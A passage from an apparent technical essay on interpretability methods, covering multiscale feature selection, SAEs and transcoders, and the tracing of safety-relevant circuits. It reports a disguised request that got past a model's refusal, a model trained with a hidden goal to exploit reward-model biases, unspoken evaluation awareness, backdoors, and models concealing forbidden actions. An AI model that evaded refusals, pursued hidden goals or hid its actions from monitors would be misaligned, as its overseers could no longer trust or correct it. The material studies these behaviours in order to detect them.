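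The list of descriptions has to be short, though. A balanced tree with 16 specific features allows 677 different cuts, and searching them over 26 layers would take about 11 million steps. With 32 features, there are 458,330 cuts, and the search would take about 5 trillion steps. An analyst with a dictionary of thousands of latents would therefore have to limit the search to a few candidates per layer, such as the nested sizes of a Matryoshka dictionary.

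### Why the residual stream breaks the chain

A transformer's attention heads and neurons do not form such a chain, because each can read what any earlier one wrote to the residual stream. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, estimated from the weights alone which components can communicate. If $W$ is the matrix with which one component writes to the stream and $R$ is the matrix with which a later one reads from it, their coupling is

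$$C=\frac{\lVert RW\rVert_F}{\lVert R\rVert_F\,\lVert W\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For two neurons, $C$ is the size of the cosine between the direction one writes and the direction the other reads. If the directions were random, $C^2$ would average 1 divided by the number of dimensions.

In seven models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, Wang found that 70–89% of head pairs had coupling far above or below this chance level. Heads communicated across many layers, and ablating one group of coupled heads reduced a model's ability to copy from earlier text by 94.7%. Strong coupling shows that the weights permit a connection, but the model may not use it on a particular prompt.

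With long-range edges, the total cost becomes

$$\sum_\ell c_\ell(k_\ell)+\sum_{\ell<\ell'}e_{\ell\ell'}(k_\ell,k_{\ell'}).$$

For 26 layers, the second sum covers 325 pairs of layers instead of 25. The best choice for the first ten layers now depends on the descriptions chosen for every later layer, so a single running total per description isn't enough. An exhaustive search would compare $3^{26}$ combinations, or about 2.5 trillion.

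A computer that looked up stored costs and checked a billion combinations per second could try every combination for the 26-layer model in about 42 minutes, but the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B would take it about 3,500 years. If the cost included an intervention test that took one second per combination, even the 26-layer model would take 80,000 years.

There is probably no fast method that minimises the total penalty for every possible set of penalties. Suppose each layer has three possible descriptions, which carry no penalty by themselves, and certain pairs of layers add a penalty of 1 if they use the same description. Finding a total of zero is then the same as colouring a network with three colours so that no linked pair matches, a problem with no known fast solution. The penalties in a real model may have more structure and be easier to minimise.

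### Approximations and what they give up

An analyst can restore the chain by describing the residual stream instead of the components that write to it. The stream after layer 10, taken over all tokens, determines everything that the later layers compute, so only neighbouring layers interact. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) divides the network this way. It joins the activations of parallel components into one vector, then works backwards from the last layer, choosing each layer's basis to suit the next layer's. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) also learns connections only between consecutive layers, linking SAE latents in GPT-2 Small.

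The drawback of graphing the residual stream is a longer circuit. If layer 3 writes a feature that layer 20 reads, an ordinary attribution graph needs two nodes and one edge. A graph of the residual stream needs 18 nodes and 17 edges, because the feature appears again at every layer in between. If every edge carries the same penalty, these repeated edges can make up most of the total penalty and push neighbouring layers towards the same resolution.

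Other approximations keep the shorter graph but simplify the search. The table gives the work for 26 layers with three descriptions each.

| Approximation | Work | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Choose each layer alone | 78 costs | all edges |
| Count only edges that span at most five layers | about 19,000 steps | 210 of the 325 pairs of layers |
| Use one description throughout each of five blocks of layers | 243 combinations | differences within a block |
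| Choose from the last layer to the first | 78 totals | the chance to revise a later layer |
| Improve one layer at a time | 78 totals per pass | any guarantee of finding the best result |

Dividing the layers into blocks seems the most sensible of these to try first, since it keeps all the long-range edges. The blocks needn't be the same size. Cho and colleagues found a sharp change after layer 0 in GPT-2 and Gemma, so that layer could be a block by itself.

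If we improve one layer at a time, best-basis selection still works within that layer. With all the other layers fixed, we can add the cost of each node's edges to the node's own cost. The total is then additive over the layer's nodes, so comparing parents with children finds that layer's best cut. In the example, if we start with the fine resolution in both layers, the total falls from 7.4 to 6.8 when we change one layer, then to 6.0 when we change the other. But if mixed resolutions required three edges instead of two, changing either layer alone would raise the total to 7.8 or 8.6. The search would then stay at 7.4 and miss the description with a total of 6.0.

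The order can matter too. Starting with layer B in the original example gives 6.0, while starting with layer A gives 6.8.

### Edges that come from the dictionaries

Some of the edges may come from the dictionaries rather than the model, and none of these searches accounts for that. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) points out that an SAE's loss depends on one layer's activations, not on the computation before or after it. A latent for US states at one layer may therefore be split into several latents at the next, even if the model passed the feature along unchanged, and the graph would then show extra edges.

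Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025), in *SCALAR*, developed a test of how many connections a pair of SAEs needs:

1. Measure how strongly each latent in the earlier SAE affects each latent in the later one.
2. Keep the $n$ strongest connections and remove the others.
3. Measure how far the model's output probabilities diverge from the original model's.
4. Repeat for many values of $n$ and calculate the area under the resulting curve.

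A low score means a few connections are enough, but the score also reflects reconstruction error.

One study compared separately trained SAEs with Staircase SAEs, in which each layer can use all the latents of earlier layers plus a new set of its own. In the Staircase SAEs, 55–75% of the active latents at any given layer came from earlier layers' sets. This suggests that much of what a layer contains is carried over from earlier layers, although sharing latents makes reuse easier.

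The main tests used a four-layer model with 216,000 parameters, trained on Shakespeare. The table shows the scores across each full transformer block. The last column divides the Staircase score by how many times more connections that design allows, which is how the researchers compare designs of different sizes.

| Block | Possible connections, relative to separate SAEs | Score, separate SAEs | Score, Staircase | Staircase score after division |
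|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | 374,000 | 348,000 | 174,000 |
| 1 | 6 times | 262,000 | 431,000 | 72,000 |
| 2 | 12 times | 337,000 | 699,000 | 58,000 |
| 3 | 20 times | 188,000 | 424,000 | 21,000 |

Staircase SAEs do better at every block on the divided scores, but only at block 0 on the undivided ones. The undivided scores are closer to what an analyst faces when reading a circuit, because the analyst has to follow the connections it contains, however many others were possible. Fillingham and colleagues report both versions and warn that inactive latents can make the divided score look better.

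They report that the divided score improved by 63% overall and the undivided one worsened by 29%, but these totals add scores in units of 10,000 to scores in units of 100,000 without converting them. With the units corrected, the divided score improved by 72% and the undivided one worsened by 64%. In GPT-2 Small, where they tested three MLP blocks on three prompts, the divided score improved by 39% and the undivided one worsened by 23%. Sharing latents across layers may make features easier to follow by name, but there is little evidence here that it makes circuits smaller.

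The study also tested Jacobian SAEs, which put a price on edges during training. The loss includes a penalty on how much each later latent changes when an earlier one changes:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{reconstruction}}+\lambda\sum_{i,j}\left|\frac{\partial z_i^{\text{later}}}{\partial z_j^{\text{earlier}}}\right| .$$

Across single MLP layers, the best penalties reduced the score by 24.5% and 9.6% in the two middle layers. In the first and last layers, every penalty the researchers tried made the score worse. So even in this tiny model, no single edge penalty suited every layer. The method also only works on pairs of SAEs on either side of one MLP, so it can't set a penalty for longer edges.

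### Overlap, missing parts and shared children

Even without the edges, the original algorithm would not be exact. In Saito and Shao's transform, building blocks from different regions of a graph are perpendicular because they share no nodes. Latents have no such separate regions, since each latent's direction can have nonzero components in every coordinate of the residual stream.

Suppose the latents for Texas and Georgia have unit-length directions with a cosine of 0.5 between them, and the activation is exactly the Texas direction. If the dictionary contains neither latent, the squared error is 1. Georgia's latent alone can reduce it to 0.75, although the text has nothing to do with Georgia. Adding the Texas latent reduces the error by 1 if the Georgia latent is absent and by 0.75 if it is already there. An analyst could replace the directions with perpendicular ones, but a layer has room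 for far fewer of these than its dictionary has latents, and the new directions might not match any features.

The alternatives in a signal's tree also all represent the full signal, whereas dictionaries leave out different amounts of the activation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) followed a common rule and chose the SAE with the number of active latents closest to 100 at each layer. On its prompts, the share of variance left unexplained ranged from 6% at layer 0 to 53% at layer 22. A description at layer 22 might be short mainly because it omits about half of the activation's variance. Comparing only descriptions with the same error would help, but a layer may not have a public dictionary accurate enough for that comparison.

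Best-basis selection also assumes a tree, in which each node has only one parent, but a specific feature can have several general ones above it. Austin belongs under both "places in Texas" and "state capitals". Suppose we need to cover Dallas, Austin and Sacramento, and each specific node has a penalty of 1 and each general node a penalty of 1.5. Comparing each general node with its two children favours the general node both times, for a total penalty of 3.0. Choosing "places in Texas" and Sacramento instead gives a total of 2.5. The separate comparisons don't lead to this choice because they count Austin twice.

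Dictionaries that allow only one parent restore the tree by dropping one of Austin's two relationships. Saito and Shao's method of building a tree from a graph has the same problem, because it requires separate regions at each level. It also ignores the direction of edges, so on an attribution graph it could put a latent and the latent it excites in one region, as if they were parts of the same concept.

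Without an agreed scale, "coarse" in layer A may not be as general as "coarse" in layer B. This is less of a problem for the search, which only compares values of the cost function. Greenspan and colleagues list several candidates for a scale in language models, including context length and the main patterns of correlation between activations. They suspect that a single natural scale, if there is one, would combine several of these.

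### Signal processing along tokens and layers

Researchers have had more success where the data already come with an order. Tamkin, Jurafsky and Goodman (2020), in *Language Through a Prism*, treated the activations of one neuron over a text as a signal in time. For a text of $N$ tokens with activations $x_1,\dots,x_N$, they computed

$$F_k=\sum_{t=1}^{N}x_t\,\cos\frac{\pi k\,(2t-1)}{2N}.$$

Each $F_k$ measures how strongly the activations follow a cosine wave, and a higher $k$ means a faster wave. The researchers divided the waves into five bands, kept one band of BERT's activations at a time, and trained classifiers on the result. The fastest band was best for identifying parts of speech, the middle band for classifying utterances in a dialogue, and the slowest for identifying a text's topic, where it also did better than the unfiltered activations.

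The paper gives periods of 1 to 2 tokens for the fastest band, but the formula implies a period of $2N/k$, or about 2 to 8 tokens for the paper's 512-token inputs. The periods for the other bands are off by the same factor of four, so the labels "word", "clause" and "sentence" are only rough.

Tamkin and colleagues then assigned each band to a fifth of the neurons in BERT's last layer and trained the model further. Accuracy on topics rose from 32.2% to 51.0%, while accuracy on parts of speech fell only from 95.9% to 94.4%. They left wavelets to future work.

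A more recent method lets each latent have its own timescale. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, give latent $j$ a state $s_t$ at token $t$, which lies between its previous state and its current activation $a_t$:

$$s_t=a_t+\lambda_j\,(s_{t-1}-a_t).$$

Training sets $\lambda_j$ to help reconstruct the model's activations. The effect of an old activation halves with every token at $\lambda_j=0.5$, and about every 69 tokens at $\lambda_j=0.99$. This is similar to Lindeberg's automatic choice of a smoothing width, but each latent keeps the same learned value for all texts.

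Most latents in Gemma 2 2B were fast, and a few were slow. The slowest could identify the current subject almost as well as latents chosen using subject labels, but automated descriptions predicted their activations less accurately than the activations of fast latents. Luo and colleagues also measured how long signals lasted in Bhalla and colleagues' temporal SAEs. Signal duration did not differ clearly between the latents assigned in advance to the high-level and low-level groups, which is a reason to learn timescales instead of fixing them.

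Numbers can provide an order too. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) examined a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Many of the model's weights and activations used only a few frequencies when described as waves over those numbers. Replacing parts of the model with the corresponding formulas did not worsen its answers and sometimes improved them. A standard mathematical basis gave a short and faithful description, but the task suggested which basis to use.

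In *Post-Hoc Understanding of Metaphor Processing in Decoder-Only Language Models*, Chakrabarti, Johnson-Leung and colleagues (2026) applied wavelets to a trained language model's activations across layers, which they say nobody had done before. They compared sentences such as "The weight crushed the box" and "The news crushed her hopes". At each layer, they projected the shared word's activation onto one direction that separates metaphorical from literal uses, which gave a signal with one number per layer. A wavelet transform then showed whether the signal changed abruptly at one layer or gradually over many.

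In all five models tested, metaphors produced a broader mix of short and long changes in a run of early to middle layers. The effect was small. In the affected layers of GPT-2 Medium, the average difference was 0.017 on a measure that ranged from 2.2 to 3.1. The researchers did not intervene on the models, so the pattern may not be necessary for understanding metaphors. A long scale in this experiment means a change spread over many layers, so it doesn't measure how general a feature is.

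None of these methods chooses between general and specific features at each layer. Four arXiv searches and one general web search in December 2026 found no published method that applies best-basis selection to a circuit's features, though they could have missed work that uses different terms or appeared elsewhere. The nearest mention was in *Energy-Gated Attention* (Zeris, 2026), which tests several ways to estimate which tokens deserve more attention in a small model. Fixed wavelets changed the model's loss by at most 0.005, while a learned direction improved it by 0.103. Zeris suggests wavelet packets with best-basis selection as a fairer test but has not yet tried them.

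## Do these tools follow general and specific features through safety-relevant circuits?

Analysts have no automatic way to set each layer's resolution, so they have to work with existing dictionaries, neurons and groupings. The quality of these matters most for behaviour that could cause harm. Suppose a model refuses to explain how to make a weapon. A specific feature for that weapon might cause the refusal directly, or it might activate a general feature for harmful requests, which then causes the refusal. If the specific feature acts directly, the model may comply when asked about a weapon its training never covered. If it acts through the general feature, an odd wording that fails to activate the specific feature may also fail to activate the general one.

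To tell these cases apart, a tool has to do four things:

1. Find the general feature, such as "harmful request".
2. Find the specific features, such as those for particular weapons or chemicals.
3. Show how the two levels are connected from layer to layer.
4. Confirm the connection by changing a feature at one level and measuring the other level as well as the model's answer.

The fourth condition is stricter than an ordinary steering experiment. Let $s$ and $g$ be the strengths of the specific and general features, both equal to 1. In one possible case, $g$ copies $s$ and the model refuses when $g\ge1$. In another, the two are independent and the model refuses when $s+g\ge2$. Ablating either feature ends the refusal in both cases. To tell the cases apart, an analyst has to ablate $s$ and measure $g$, which falls to 0 only if it copies $s$.

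### Refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. The model refuses because the mixture gives off a toxic gas, although it will advertise either product alone. Features for the two words therefore can't explain the refusal by themselves. The researchers traced the circuit backwards from the word "I", because this model's refusals usually begin with "I apologize".

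To look for structure beyond this one prompt, the researchers used the transcoder's weights to estimate how strongly pairs of latents interact across prompts. They started from a latent for harmful requests and traced backwards to latents for particular instances and categories of harm, then forwards to refusal latents in deeper layers. They also traced 200 varied harmful prompts and ranked the latents by their average influence. Several dozen latents were consistently influential when the model refused, and these were strongly connected to one another.

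Specific latents, such as one for backdoors in hacking, fire mostly on ordinary documents, while general latents fire on many kinds of harmful request, typically in a conversation between a user and an assistant. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns many separate categories of harm during its initial training on documents, and that finetuning it into an assistant then connects these categories to a general feature.

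Dictionaries trained only on the initial training data also contained very few refusal latents. An analyst using such a dictionary might find the specific features and wrongly conclude that the model has no general one. A larger dictionary wouldn't necessarily help, because whether it captures the general feature depends on its training text as well as its number of latents.

The general level isn't a single feature either. The directions of the influential latents fell weakly into several groups by meaning, so refusal seems more complicated than a yes/no decision along one direction. A supernode labelled "harmful request" would hide these groups. Earlier features also seem to drive the general level. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models* (2025) cites work by Lee and colleagues, who traced SAE features that causally activate a refusal direction later in the computation.

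The clearest path from specific to general features is in the graph for a direct request for instructions to make a bomb, which contains every step, each broader than the last. The word "bomb" activates latents for bombs and weapons. Together with "make", these activate latents for making a bomb, which activate latents for requests about dangerous weapons. These and latents for dialogue then activate a group of latents for harmful requests and refusals, which promotes "I".

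### A request in disguise

Lindsey and colleagues then studied a prompt that disguised the same request. The model spelled out the hidden word and began to comply before stopping. The graph contained no sign that the model had recognised the word before writing it. Several groups of latents each promoted a fragment of the word, and the fragments were combined only in the output. The specific feature that normally starts the refusal was missing at that stage.

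It is less obvious why the model didn't refuse once the word had appeared. Latents for bombs and for requests for instructions were then active, but latents for harmful requests mostly stayed off. The two best candidates reached only about 30% and 10% of their peak strength on the plain request. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the model had not combined the subject with the request.

To test this, they activated a latent for "make a bomb" at the word "bomb". This switched on the harmful-request latents and could make the model refuse immediately. They also tried early latents that respond to "bomb" in more general contexts. These raised the probability of refusal from almost nothing to as much as 6%, but refusal did not become the most likely response at any strength they tried.

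This experiment almost fully meets the fourth condition, because the researchers changed a specific feature and measured both the general features and the answer. It also shows why grouping by topic can be too coarse. A single "bomb" node would combine a bomb-related latent that can trigger refusal with others that barely affect it. The main reservation is that the researchers used ten times the strength that the "make a bomb" latent reached later in the same response. The experiment therefore shows that the connection exists, but not how much it contributes at normal strength.

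The connection also depends on attention. The attribution graph holds attention patterns fixed, but the intervention produced a refusal only when the researchers let them change. The same problem affected their account of why the model eventually stopped itself. When they set some latents for the start of a new sentence to zero, the model mostly refused more directly if attention was frozen, but continued to comply if attention could change. An analyst who ran only the frozen version would have drawn the opposite conclusion about safety.

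Even so, the refusal study shows that a tool can follow both general and specific features on some prompts. It is unclear how often this works. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that tracing gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of all the prompts they tried, but they don't give a separate figure for refusals, and they describe their published examples as a biased sample of successes.

### A general goal behind a specific habit

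The same paper traced a model with a hidden goal. Marks and another group of colleagues had trained it to exploit the biases of reward models, which score answers during training. Its training documents included a fictional study of these biases, and further training penalised it for mentioning them. One supposed bias was a preference for poems followed by a verse about the poem itself. The model added such verses about 85% of the time, although it had never been directly trained to do so.

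Lindsey and colleagues trained a transcoder with 10 million latents and found one for the idea of reward-model biases. In ordinary documents, it fired almost exclusively on text about the fictional study. It also fired on all 100 short conversations tested, whatever their subject, but on only one of the same 100 messages without the conversation format. Five related latents each fired on 19% to 100% of the conversations and at most 3% of the plain messages.

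The graph for the extra verse contains both general and specific latents. The general latents for reward-model biases combine with latents for poetry to activate groups of latents for adding something to a finished text. Inhibiting the general latents reduced the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. The remaining 12% could come from latents the researchers missed or from a route that doesn't depend on this goal.

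A monitor that tracked only the general latents would raise an alarm in almost every conversation without indicating what the model was about to do. A monitor for poetry alone would detect when the model might add an extra verse, but not why. An analyst needs both signals to predict the extra verse, and needs to know that the underlying latents act together.

This case is favourable because the researchers knew about the goal in advance and the transcoder's training text included the fictional study. That training text also explains how a dictionary trained only on documents could contain the general feature here, when similar dictionaries contained few refusal features. If a model acquired a goal by accident, there might be no documents describing that goal.

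Sometimes the graph includes specific steps but no general reason for them. In another example, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a calculation it couldn't do and told it what answer the user had reached. The model worked backwards from that answer to invent an intermediate result. The graph contains the numbers and the backwards division, and changing the user's answer consistently changed the model's final answer. But the graph contains no feature for pleasing the user, or anything else that explains why the model relied on the user's answer. The researchers suspect that such a feature acts by directing attention, which the method doesn't trace.

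### Harm pressure

Another group at Anthropic examined attention directly in a note for the November 2025 *Circuits Updates*. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 of their two-option multiple-choice questions. When a statement of harmful intent came before each question, it answered only 62 correctly (48.1%), roughly what guessing would produce. Anthropic calls this effect harm pressure and asks readers to treat the results as preliminary.

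The model still seemed to represent the right answer. A latent for correct answers fired more strongly on the correct option than on the wrong one in 93% of cases. But the attention heads that normally carry the correct option forward often attended to the wrong one.

An attention head scores each earlier position by comparing a query from the current token with a key from that position. If latents with strengths $a_i$ and directions $u_i$ make up the activation at the current token, and latents with strengths $b_j$ and directions $v_j$ make up the earlier one, the score is approximately

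$$\sum_i\sum_j a_i\,b_j\;u_i^{\top}W\,v_j ,$$

where the matrix $W$ comes from the head's weights. Each term belongs to one pair of latents, so an analyst can see which pairs raise the score and which lower it.

Two kinds of latent pair mattered here. A latent for needing an answer and the latent for correct answers together raised the score, while a latent that the researchers call "refuse and redirect" and latents for detecting harm together lowered it. The second interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs measured at a typical head of this kind.

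This can reverse the answer. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the usual pair adds 3 to the correct option's score and 1 to the wrong option's, while the harm pair subtracts 2.5 and 0.2. The totals are then 0.5 and 0.8, so the head attends more to the wrong option. Removing "refuse and redirect" restores the scores to 3 and 1. Making the wrong option seem more harmful also corrects the answer if it lowers that option's total below 0.5.

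The results matched both predictions. Suppressing "refuse and redirect" restored accuracy to 93%, and strengthening the harm latents on the wrong option restored it to 81%. Suppressing the harm latents on the correct option didn't consistently restore the right answer in the real model, though it should in the made-up example, where that option's score would return to 3.

The researchers suggest that the model may assess harm gradually over many layers, so that suppressing the latents they identified isn't enough. The interventions on harm latents also had to cover more layers, including earlier ones, whereas a single layer was enough for "refuse and redirect". Some of the interaction came from the dictionary's error, which they had not fully explained. If harm detection is spread over many layers, a method that assigns it to one layer will miss part of it.

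The "refuse and redirect" latent seems general. The researchers found signs that it also reduces attention to medical symptoms when users ask for a diagnosis, and to requests for help with fraud. But they did not trace the steps from a particular kind of harm to the harm-detection latents. The study therefore identifies a link through attention that attribution graphs omit, but leaves out most of the path leading to it.

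### Twenty groups for medical advice

Arora and colleagues studied harmful medical advice in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using ADAG, which groups neurons by the tokens that drive them and the outputs they promote. Chowdhury and colleagues had found a prompt that sometimes led the model to recommend a dangerous dose, and had written 150 variants with similar meanings. Depending on the variant, the model gave harmful advice between 0% and 88.5% of the time, which suggests that details of wording matter a great deal.

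Arora and colleagues traced a circuit for every variant and sorted the neurons into 20 groups. For each group, they correlated its attribution score with the rate of harmful advice across the variants. They then set one group's activations to zero or doubled them on the original prompt, and generated 50 answers each time. Without either change, 28% of the answers were harmful.

| Group | Neurons | Correlation with harmful advice | Harmful answers when set to zero | Harmful answers when doubled |
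|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redirecting to safety after the word "pills" | 13 | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| Responding to a word of complaint | 23 | +0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 51 | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |
| Deflecting for medication safety | 23 | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
| Framing unsafe advice about pills | 38 | +0.24 | 56% | 38% |

Removing either of the top two groups has the effect its correlation suggests. Across the variants, more activity in the safety group goes with less harmful advice, and removing the group increases harmful advice on the original prompt. Both results are reversed for the complaint group. A correlation of 0.7 accounts for about half of the variance between prompts, which is a lot for a few dozen neurons.

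Setting either of the next two groups to zero eliminated harmful answers, and doubling either appeared to increase them. The correlation misleadingly suggests that these groups protect the user, because both are more active on variants with less harmful advice. The label "deflecting for medication safety" is no more reliable than the correlation. For the last group, harmful advice seemed to increase whether the researchers removed the group or doubled it.

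Arora and colleagues offer an explanation for the group labelled "urgent medication reminders". It acts mainly at the final token before the answer and seems to help the model follow instructions in general. If so, it is a general feature with a specific label. ADAG wrote the label from prompts that were all about medication, so it had no opportunity to observe what the neurons do elsewhere. (Elsewhere in the paper, the same group has the label "medical pronouns".)

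The numbers are also rough. With 50 answers per condition, the uncertainty is about five or six percentage points, so the fall from 28% to 20% when the safety group doubled may be due to chance. Steering also made more answers incoherent. The share was 21% with the safety group at zero, compared with 5% without steering. The baseline depends on the judge too, since Chowdhury and colleagues found harmful advice only 5.5% of the time on the same prompt.

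This study connects groups of neurons to a harmful behaviour. The two clearest groups respond to particular words, but the study doesn't identify a general feature for danger that those words activate. The researchers steered each group alone and scored the model's answers, so the experiment can't show whether one group acts through another.

### Both levels over several layers

The four studies satisfy different parts of the test.

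| Case | General features | Specific features | Links between them | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | harmful requests | kinds of harm, making a bomb | several layers, but without the causes of attention | a specific feature activated the general ones and the refusal |
| Hidden goal | reward-model biases | poetry, adding a verse | several layers, but without the causes of attention | inhibiting the general features reduced the behaviour |
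| Harm pressure | refuse and redirect, harm detection | none for particular harms | one step, through attention | successful from the refusal side, inconsistent from the harm side |
| Medical advice | possibly following instructions | words in the prompt | not tested | each group changed the answer when steered alone |

None of these studies uses a Matryoshka or Tree SAE, which are designed to represent general and specific features together. The refusal and hidden-goal studies use cross-layer transcoders, the study of harm pressure uses a crosscoder, and ADAG uses neurons. The evidence for Matryoshka and Tree SAEs comes mostly from one layer at a time and from features such as a word's first letter, so it doesn't show that these SAEs can be used to trace a general and a specific safety feature through several layers.

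Nested dictionaries could help by reducing absorption, which can remove a general step from a graph, as it did with "starts with S". If a weapons latent absorbed the general latent for harmful requests, an analyst might infer that the model has a separate safeguard for weapons and expect that safeguard to survive a change that damages the general feature.

The general latents fired in Claude 3.5 Haiku's response to the plain bomb request, so absorption was not complete. Partial absorption could still have weakened them and made their connections look less important. Comparing ordinary and nested transcoders on the same set of refusals would show how much this matters, provided both had the same error at each layer.

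### Is the general feature really about harm?

A feature that fires on many harmful requests may represent something other than harm. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026) tested several small models on biology questions and on questions about substances that are illegal in the United States but not biologically toxic. Some models refused questions about these substances more often than questions about hazardous biology, which suggests that refusal followed legality or notoriety more closely than danger. If such a model has a general feature that fires before refusals, "harmful" could be the wrong label for it. Two of the models, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Phi-3-mini, treated 83–87% of harmless biology as hazardous, so "about biology" might be a better label for such a feature in those models.

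An analyst could distinguish between these labels by testing requests that are illegal but safe, legal but dangerous, or merely alarming. Probe prompting uses the same approach to learn whether a latent detects "is" or predicts "capital".

*BioRefusalAudit* also uses a divergence score to compare each model's visible response with its SAE activations. It calculated the full score for two models, using Google's general-purpose SAE for Gemma 2 2B and a specially trained biology SAE for Gemma 4 E2B. The score can reveal a mismatch between response and activations within either model. But both the model and the SAE differ between the two cases, so a difference in scores wouldn't show whether a specialised SAE is better.

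Labels can misstate how general a feature is, even when the feature is harmless. Researchers at Anthropic collected ten groups of three to five latents with similar-looking descriptions. Only one latent in each group changed the answer to a given prompt when inhibited. For a question about the colour of a sapphire, the words promoted by three latents suggested that all three concerned blue. But one was not specific to blue in either the texts that activated it or the latents it fed into. The researchers interpret it as more general, so an analyst who relied on the promoted words would have labelled it too specifically.

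### Simpler tools for narrower questions

Analysts often only need to know whether a request is harmful, and they may not need a circuit for that. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs help detect harmful intent in prompts unlike those used to train the detector. The SAEs did worse than linear probes, which also needed little compute. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

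Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached a similar conclusion on a wider set of tasks. SAEs at first looked promising for finding misleading correlations and poor-quality data, and for building probes that read several tokens, but simple methods without SAEs achieved similar results. Kantamneni and colleagues don't rule out that SAEs are useful for other tasks.

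Detection covers only the first two parts of the test. A probe's resolution depends on its labels, so labeling prompts as harmful or harmless produces a coarse probe, and labeling those about chemical weapons produces a finer one. A pair of probes at different layers could show that both properties are present, but not that one causes the other. That SAEs do worse than probes at detection is therefore not direct evidence that they describe circuits badly. It is still a reason for concern, because if an SAE loses information about harm that a probe can detect, that information may end up in the circuit's error nodes.

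In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues at DeepMind announced a broader change of strategy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Their team had shifted from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to specific problems on the way to safe advanced AI, measuring progress on tasks that stand in for those problems. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda names Anthropic's study of evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence. In that study, simple steering worked better than more complicated methods.

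Neurons are a middle option because they require neither labels nor a trained dictionary. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons in open models by the text that activates them and by what they contribute to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons' outputs worked about as well as trained methods when used as steering vectors.

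They may be most useful for auditing a finetuned model. Each neuron in that model has an obvious counterpart in the version before finetuning, so an analyst can compare the two without matching latents across dictionaries. Shone and Dunlap tried this on models with deliberately created faults:

- backdoors, where a particular trigger switches on a behaviour
- emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely
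- subliminal learning, where a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output

The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. The researchers also found that finetuning reuses functions that neurons already had from initial training. This fits Lindsey and colleagues' idea that finetuning connects existing features for particular harms to a general refusal, although the finding concerns different models and behaviours.

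Shone and Dunlap's other case study concerns "unlearning", which trains a model to forget hazardous knowledge. They examined public models that had unlearned material from a cybersecurity test. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and those that worked on varied questions seemed to rely on something like a backdoor. A model can score low on the test whether the knowledge is hidden or erased, so an analyst needs to find both the specific facts and the more general mechanism that suppresses them.

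### Descriptions in ordinary language

Another approach is to ask a language model what an activation contains. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model under study. The verbalizer $V$ turns an activation $x$ into a written description, and the reconstructor $R$ turns the description back into an activation. Reinforcement learning adjusts both so that

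$$R(V(x))\approx x .$$

The arrangement resembles an SAE but uses a passage of text instead of a list of active latents. It needs no fixed dictionary size, and one description can mention both "a harmful request" and the particular chemical involved, so in principle it is easy to read the general and specific levels together.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used these autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so, and the researchers checked their findings with independent methods. On a test in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with access to the descriptions did better than the alternatives. They could succeed even without the misaligned model's training data. These conditions are closer to a real investigation than those of the hidden-goal study,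 where the researchers knew the goal.

The training explicitly rewards descriptions only for helping to rebuild the activation, not for being true. The reconstruction error doesn't penalize a false detail that has no effect on the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions became more informative during training, but an informative description can still contain errors.

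A description of one activation also doesn't show how its contents are linked. It might include "the user wants to make a weapon" and "this request is harmful" without showing whether the model inferred one from the other. The Effective Altruism Forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation produced the explanation, and that the verbalizer may invent the thoughts an analyst hopes to monitor. The post also argues that measuring interpretability by its practical results will crowd out work aimed at understanding. The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 is some evidence that practical tools can also lead to understanding, but it doesn't answer the objection about tracing.

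Anthropic has nevertheless moved in this direction. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that its interpretability team long aimed to decompose models completely into understandable parts. Over the past year, the team has shifted towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards studying models at different levels of abstraction. Tools that turn activations into text now underlie monitors that Anthropic uses in production, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

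One reason for the shift is that a model's written reasoning may become less useful for monitoring. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another is that Claude and other systems have already misbehaved, including by attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions.

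Investigating such an incident often means finding out what the model was "thinking" and which details of the situation led it to act. A written description may be enough to show that the model represented its action as forbidden. But to learn whether a particular detail led to the action, and whether it did so through a more general feature, an investigator still has to trace the connection and test it by intervention.
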